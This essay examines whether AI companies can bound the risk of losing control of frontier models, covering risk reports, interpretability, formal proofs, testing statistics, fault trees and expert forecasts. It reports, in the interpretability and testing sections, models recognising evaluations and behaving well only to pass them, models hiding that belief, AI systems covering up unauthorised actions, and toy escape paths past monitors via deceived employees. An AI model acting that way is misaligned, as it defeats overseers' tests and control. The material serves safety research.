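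A written argument also gives reviewers something specific to dispute. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could bring up Knight Capital only because the company had stated its assumption about stealth. If Google DeepMind had only put the risk at 0.1%, the reviewers could have called the number too low but couldn't have identified the mistake. Readers can also see when an argument may no longer hold. Anyone who has read that Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe because it lacks stealth or situational awareness will know to ask about those abilities when the next model comes out.

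Publishing a detailed written account can force a company to be more exact about its safeguards. Three days after publishing its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the description of its monitoring system to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of it. The correction matters to anyone judging how well the monitoring would work, and Anthropic would have had no reason to make it if it had published only a percentage.

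The August report contained a more serious admission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A reader who knows this can ask why Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months and whether other systems have similar gaps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems that the August report disclosed, including AI agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions with access to sensitive resources.

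These examples are good reasons to reject a number with no basis, but few critics have asked for one. Tegmark and others want an estimate accompanied by the reasoning behind it. Anthropic could add a probability range to each of its eight claims without cutting any of its argument. Readers could then see how much each claim contributes to the total, and whether the change from "very low" to "low" was a small revision or a large one. The ranges might be wide, but that would still show readers how much uncertainty the evidence leaves.

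Openness is also limited when the company decides what to disclose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports and expresses hope that other developers will adopt them, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. When Anthropic published its company-wide report in February 2026, for example, the filters on the contractor platforms had been off for about nine months. An outsider with only the published argument could have checked its logic but not whether the filters were running.

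## Guarantees as a goal for later

A company that can't guarantee its model's safety today may still be working towards a guarantee. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have all at some point treated stronger assurances as something research might provide. The evidence for this includes company goals, grants to researchers, and hopes that a company or an employee mentioned in passing.

### What the companies have promised and paid for

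Anthropic's aim is the firmest because it has a date. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay on his personal website, that the company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is weaker than a commitment because he didn't name anything Anthropic would do or stop doing if it missed the date.

Amodei compares the tool he wants to an MRI scanner. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. Testers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all of them. Amodei comes closest to the critics' demand when he writes that better interpretability could help developers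 "set bounds on the range of possible errors".

Amodei bet that a reliable scanner would exist within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. In the same essay he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the AI came that early and the scanner took the full five to ten years, people would have to manage without the scanner for three to nine years. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability, but even the whole lead would be shorter than three years.

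Anthropic could also meet its 2027 goal in full and still be far from a bound like Russell's. Suppose again that a model has a 5% chance of hidden misalignment, and that a scan catches nine in ten misaligned models with no false alarms. A clean scan would lower the chance to about 0.5%, which is a big improvement in the estimate. To lower it to one in a hundred million, the scan could miss only about one misaligned model in five million, a much stricter standard than detecting "most" problems.

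Google DeepMind and OpenAI have funded research. According to the July 2026 AI Safety Index, robust safety guarantees are among the priorities of Google DeepMind's AI Safety Research Fund. This priority matches what the critics want, but it doesn't oblige the company to apply the research to Gemini, and a robust guarantee may not include a probability.

Other safety grants have less to do with guarantees. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million, with several partners, for research on the safety of many AI agents working alongside each other. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created. The institute lists Anthropic among the fund's other backers.

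OpenAI's grant is about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of a fund of more than £27 million. The fund supports work in fields from cryptography to game theory. Researchers in some of these fields prove theorems, so one of them might well prove something useful about overseeing AI. But OpenAI doesn't mention proofs or guarantees in the announcement, and it left the choice of projects to the fund. It wanted to support ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped scaling as expected. The grant seems to be a backup rather than a change of plan, since OpenAI continues to rely on iterative deployment for its own work.

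Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, has aimed at guarantees much more directly. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a programme with £59 million in funding, about ten times what OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build an AI "gatekeeper". It said there had been very little research on quantitative guarantees because people considered them impossible or impractical.

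The other statements are hopes. OpenAI's safety policy suggests that future AI might make formal verification practical, and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety says that theoretical guarantees could be more robust if they are developed in time. At xAI, co-founder Christian Szegedy was most closely associated with the idea. He co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" in 2024 and left the company in early 2025. The paper set out his own view, but xAI's early research goal of formal guarantees for code gave that view some official backing.

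### Proofs become cheap

The hope about formal verification has held up best. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The same skill applies to software because a proof about a program is also mathematics. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing such proofs suits language models unusually well. Their tendency to invent facts is a problem in most uses, but here a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to trust the model, a point Tegmark and Omohundro had relied on in 2023.

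Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic's researchers, who worked with the company Theorem, note that such proofs used to take experts years. Claude's proofs were about the compiled code that the computer runs, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the programmer's code correctly.

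A proof can cover far more cases than testing. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. An engineer testing a billion of them every second would need around 10²² years to finish, but one proof can cover them all. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* hopefully concludes that defenders could prove flaws aren't there instead of racing to patch each new one. Galois sells formal-methods work, so it has a commercial interest in this future, but Anthropic's 123 libraries make that future much more believable than it was in 2023. They also partly provide the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds had asked for, at least for ordinary software.

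These results help with the verifier, one of the three parts of a guarantee. In mathematics, the other two parts take almost no work. The local smoothing conjecture had a precise statement long before anyone proved it, so OpenAI's models didn't have to decide what to prove. They also didn't need a world model, since nothing outside mathematics could make the theorem false. A company that wanted to prove that people would keep control of its next model would have to supply both a precise statement of what to prove and a world model.

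The difficulty already shows up in everyday programming. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He asked a Claude model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run can't yet establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to the formal model and specification that the AI wrote. If the AI misunderstood what the code was for, it could produce a valid proof of the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that would profit from helping customers write specifications, but their argument is sound regardless of that interest.

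Verified software could still make an AI company safer, because a lot of safety depends on the ordinary code around the model. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed to run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. Engineers could specify that no answer reaches a user without passing through the filter, then prove that the software obeys this rule. The proof might have exposed the gap if the specification had covered the contractor platforms. Engineers would still need to test how well the filter recognises dangerous answers.

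A company could use the same approach to prove that an AI agent can't open a network connection unless a person approves it. This guarantee would hold however badly the model behaved, even if nobody understood its inner workings, so it would be valuable for a model nobody fully trusts. But it wouldn't stop the model from persuading an employee to approve the connection. If software flaws accounted for half the risk of an escape, a perfect proof would remove that half, and the company would still have to estimate the rest.

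### Interpretability lowers its sights

Developers would need to understand the model itself to make strong claims about it, and ambitions for that understanding have shrunk. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Speaking for himself in a July 2025 podcast interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he didn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understood enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

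His host, Wiblin, summed up the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. A tool that did this would have an 81% chance of detecting a given dangerous concept on a single look. Repeated looks would catch nearly everything the tool had missed by chance, but never the 10% of concepts it couldn't detect at all, so the chance of missing the dangerous concept would level off at about 10%. That would be useful for auditing a model but not for proving a bound of one in a million.

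In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of problems they could make measurable progress on. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though they couldn't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. The post sets out the team's research strategy and isn't a Google DeepMind policy on guarantees.

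Part of their reason was experience with sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's tangled internal activity into individual concepts. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found ways to make the reconstructed activity match the original more closely. But the researchers didn't know how close a match they needed or what a given error meant for their understanding of the model. A developer would have to know exactly what such errors meant to base a safety bound on the technique. The researchers had also predicted that detectors built this way would work better on unfamiliar inputs, which mostly turned out to be false. Sparse autoencoders may also miss most of a model's concepts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million in one mid-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

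Nanda and colleagues also give an example of how partial understanding can help. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

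If Anthropic had run 1,000 tests and seen no failures, the statistical rule that engineers can use for accident-free flying hours would have put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The rate with the pattern removed was more than 25 times that limit. The rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently. Interpretability helped to correct the estimate but didn't produce an upper limit, because subtracting the pattern only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

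Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year after Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers can't rely as much on reading a model's written reasoning. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

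The team has made progress by turning a model's internal activity into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a snapshot of the target model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

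A description can carry enough information to rebuild the snapshot and still mislead a human reader, because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. A tool that produces such descriptions gives a verifier better evidence, but it can't yet certify that a dangerous thought is absent.

Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet have a tool that can "reliably detect most model problems". Anthropic had four weeks left when the update came out if "by 2027" meant before the year began. If it meant by the end of 2027, the company still has a year, and the new priorities may help, because a monitor can catch most problems without anyone understanding the whole model. The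 change of direction is a bigger setback for Amodei's other hopes, of bounding a model's errors and blocking every jailbreak, because these depend on knowing that nothing has been missed.

Some researchers think the field gave up on full understanding too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. A companion study he co-wrote, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that individual neurons in language models were also predictable and easy to describe briefly.

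Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both researchers at Anthropic, one of them on a fellowship, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron looked confusing because it responded both to a password-cracking program and to a question about the Bible. Both times it was adding the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

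OpenAI has shown commercial interest in this work, though that doesn't amount to a plan for guarantees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

If Cammarata is right, researchers might one day read a frontier model much as programmers read source code. This would remove a large obstacle for the verifier, which currently has to treat the network as unreadable numbers. Developers would still have to work out what millions of readable parts do together and which results count as harm. Anthropic's verification team describes most software as "riddled with bugs", even though programmers can read every line they write.

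## Whether the risk can be given a number

Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe by inspecting its internals, but developers can count how often its behavior goes wrong. Developers and their critics disagree about whether this or any other method can produce a meaningful number for the risk of loss of control.

### What clean tests can show

The 3/n rule for accident-free flying hours also applies to tests if a system has the same probability p of failing each test and the results are independent. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can use as an upper bound the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million tests without a failure,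 and a bound of one in a hundred million requires about 300 million.

Engineers call this zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as a well-established technique and notes that the simple version assumes the same probability of failure on every run. The largest developers could afford enough tests to establish a moderately strict bound. If a long test of an AI agent costs $10, three million tests would cost $30 million, and three hundred million would cost $3 billion.

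As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That claim also requires a prior, which is a judgment, made before testing, of how likely each possible failure rate is.

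The prior can matter more than the tests. Suppose a model either fails once in 1,000 tests on average or never fails, and it passes 3,000 tests. Someone who began at even odds should now think there is about a 5% chance that the model is faulty. Someone who began 99% sure that it was faulty should still think the chance is 83%.

Clean results are also weak evidence about very rare harms. If a model causes harm once in a million attempts, a run of 10,000 tests will come out clean 99% of the time, almost as often as it would for a perfectly safe model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The paper concludes that the field should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

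Some of the zero results that companies publish can't support even the simple calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Google DeepMind's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. For a model that fails all 30 attempts at each of 40 challenges, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.25% if all 1,200 attempts are independent, but about 7% if each challenge counts as one test. A reported "0%" can also include a few successes, since four in 1,000 rounds down to zero. The audit covered too few documents to show how common these problems are.

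Newer methods can handle systems that do fail during testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running upper limit on the chance that the next input will produce a failure nobody has seen before. Testing can stop once the limit drops below a chosen threshold. The method doesn't require a list of possible failures, but it assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is reasonable for a program that sorts scanned invoices.

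### Why loss of control breaks the assumptions

Tests of whether an AI agent might escape wouldn't be independent, because copies of a model share the same faults. Pollsters who interview several people in each neighbourhood have a similar problem. To correct for it, they divide their sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews per neighbourhood and ρ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each, and ρ is 0.1. By this formula, the three million tests count as only about 10,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the probability of escape rises from one in a million to about one in 3,300. The formula is only a rough guide for rare events, but it shows why a company can't get a strict bound by rerunning the same scenarios.

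The graders may not be independent either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. A grader built from a model similar to the one it is grading could share that model's blind spots.

Tests also differ from real use, and a clean record can widen the difference. A company that has seen an agent behave well for months has good reason to give it longer tasks, more passwords and less supervision. The agent then faces opportunities that the tests didn't include and the bound doesn't cover.

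The record is weaker still if the model recognises tests. If it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does, only one test in ten is informative, and the bound becomes ten times looser. If it recognises every test, the company learns nothing from three million clean results about how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. To correct for this, the company would need to know what share of the tests the model recognised, but a model can recognise a test without saying so, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Casper and Mindermann describe this kind of behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

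Finally, counting failures works only if people can survive them. The aviation industry can record a crash and carry on, but after a permanent loss of control there might be nobody in a position to update the figures. The record will therefore look clean until the first failure. It is also very short, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago. Even if each year were a fair, independent trial, four years without a failure would rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%.

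### Building a number from parts

Other industries also have limits they can't test directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that American regulators require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, as they do for reactors.

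One way to do this is with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree runs the other way, from a first failure to its possible consequences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors.

In a toy fault tree for an AI escape, the agent needs a way out of its computing environment, and the monitor has to miss the attempt. The way out could be a software flaw, with a 1% chance, or an employee whom the agent deceives, with a 2% chance, so the chance of having a way out is about 3%. If the monitor misses one attempt in ten, the chance of an escape is about 0.3%.

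That answer is only as accurate as the tree. If the agent could also bribe a contractor and nobody thought of it, the calculation gives that path a probability of zero. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that classical methods need failures that people can specify in advance, which isn't possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They also warn that most current risk models assume the parts are independent. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. In the toy example, an agent that can deceive an employee may also get past the monitor more than one time in ten.

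*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of probability will have to rely heavily on expert judgement, because loss of control has no precedent. It notes that America's nuclear regulator already uses expert judgement successfully. But nuclear experts can draw on decades of records from pumps and valves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" and says the limits of expert judgement in this field are underexplored. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that experts may give too much weight to a recent, much-discussed failure.

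### What happened when researchers tried

In the most detailed attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimated these factors for attackers with no real help from AI, then estimated how each would change once AI could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

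The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine supplied estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. They answered separately, discussed their differences, then answered again. To scale up the process, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and asked a human expert to check the results for implausible figures.

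The researchers estimated with their models that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance that each step would succeed, but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. For one factor, a human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI starting point. The models multiply factors together, so errors compound. If each of four factors is double what it should be, the total is 16 times too high. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

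This case was also comparatively easy because criminals attack companies every day, and insurers and police keep records. Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend their method to work for loss of control as well, but nobody could supply a historical baseline for that risk.

Studies of biological risk show how far expert forecasts can miss. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities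 Test, on which xAI had once proposed to cap scores.

Most respondents didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk five times their headline figure. The experts also thought that stronger protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders would remove most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, these measures would lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

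*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar range by modelling attacks by lone individuals. If AI helped many more science graduates make such viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Forecasters made the opposite error about a later experiment, overestimating how many novices would succeed with AI. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned some of them access to AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three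 main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%.

AI passed a written virology test sooner than experts had expected, but it helped less at a laboratory bench than they had predicted. A company can't correct for both errors by raising or lowering every expert forecast. The experts also disagreed with each other. The middle half of their forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

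The forecasts closest to the critics' question concern AI catastrophes in general. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 10% is about 0.14% a year, or 140,000 times Russell's limit. No plausible adjustment would close that gap, although the forecast and the limit describe different events. People could lose control of AI without mass deaths, and misuse could kill many people while the AI stayed under control.

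A median also hides disagreement. In an earlier exercise with 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%. Past accuracy doesn't yet show which group to trust more. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term forecasts from a 2022 tournament and found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

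### The September 2026 controversy

People at the companies give their own figures anyway, usually as a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Few people outside the field paid attention until 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

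Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him in public. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* quotes Hubinger on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he also said current risks were low, though this got much less attention.

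Axios described the reaction to Hubinger's post as an online panic, and compared the post to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people took the post for either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory is weak, because prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the danger.

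Weeks earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models' misalignment as "low". Hubinger's figure doesn't contradict that rating, because Anthropic assessed particular models under existing safeguards, while Hubinger was talking about whatever anyone might build over the next ten years. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. If current risks are low, most of Hubinger's 10% must come later, from more capable systems.

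The other figures from company leaders are less specific. The table includes those that Axios and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attribute to Amodei and Musk.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
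| Dario Amodei, to Axios in 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

Amodei's wording covers more than the loss of control that Engels and colleagues took him to mean. A war or a dictatorship that relied on perfectly obedient AI could also count as something going catastrophically wrong.

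Sam Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he gave no probability in that statement. In September he told Axios only that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates, but none from Altman or Demis Hassabis, though either may have given one elsewhere. LeCun called any such estimate a wild guess, but still considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

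The figures from Anthropic and xAI are not far from those of other researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), such numbers are hard to compare because many people don't specify a time period, "doom" can mean anything from extinction to disempowerment, and the answers depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop.

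### Why these figures are not bounds

Hubinger's ">10%" gives only a lower bound, so it is consistent with a belief of 11% or 90%. Amodei's 10–25% also has an upper bound, but he didn't derive the range from a model or say what evidence would prove it wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

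These figures also can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a thousand days can count how many of those days were wet, but Hubinger has made one forecast about one decade. Human survival to 2036 is the most likely outcome whether the risk is near 10% or one in a million, so it would do little to show which estimate was better. Axios concluded that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds.

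These are also personal views. Hubinger wrote "I personally", and his estimate isn't Anthropic's, even though he is senior there. It also doesn't answer question 84 of the 2024 survey, which was about the risk a company would accept, not the risk its staff expect.

Critics such as Russell and Tegmark reply that someone who can state a probability can be asked to justify it. In the Boeing example, a regulator would immediately ask the head of safety how the company had arrived at one in ten.

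Justifying the figure would start with splitting it into steps. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk. A second researcher who puts the same three chances at 95%, 12% and 90% also gets about 10%, despite disagreeing widely about each step. If superintelligence then became certain, the first researcher's figure would double to 20%, while the second's would rise only to about 11%.

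The strongest reason to publish the parts of a risk estimate is that experts can then pinpoint where they disagree. Murray, Quarks and colleagues argue that the detailed numbers in their cyber models allow this, while purely qualitative assessments don't. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

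Defenders of the companies can answer that the parts would be guesses too. Axios observes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hubinger meant only that, three invented probabilities would look more rigorous without being better founded. But some of the parts can be tied much more closely to evidence than the total can. Researchers can measure how often monitors catch a model that is trying to deceive them, and forecasters can check whether AI gains a given ability when they predicted it would.

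Some evidence also suggests that this kind of scrutiny changes people's minds. After the laboratory experiment, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions, then gave new estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed noticeably. The forecasters could still all be wrong, but they were responding to the same evidence.

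## Whether a reasoned judgement can stand in for a bound

Anthropic already publishes many parts of a risk estimate, but it expresses them in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" and combines them by judgement instead of arithmetic. Its verdict of "low" can replace a number only if the same method would have led to a different verdict for a more dangerous model. METR examined the argument in October 2026 and wasn't confident that the verdict would have been different.

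### METR's review of the "low" verdict

Jurkovic and two colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. They read the internal version, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on that document, so they judged Anthropic's reasoning from evidence Anthropic had chosen to include.

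Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and didn't alter any conclusion. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards because it had doubts about both. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the withheld examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

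METR (2026) had raised related problems in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how reliably the alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model that could tell when it was being tested. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

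The clearest gap between a conclusion and the evidence offered for it came in May, when METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. This additional evidence appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it couldn't have justified the release.

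In both May and October, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. The agreement is fairly reassuring about the models. But if a model is plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, a poor argument will reach the right conclusion as easily as a good one, so the method's record so far is little evidence of how it would perform on a model that is close to dangerous.

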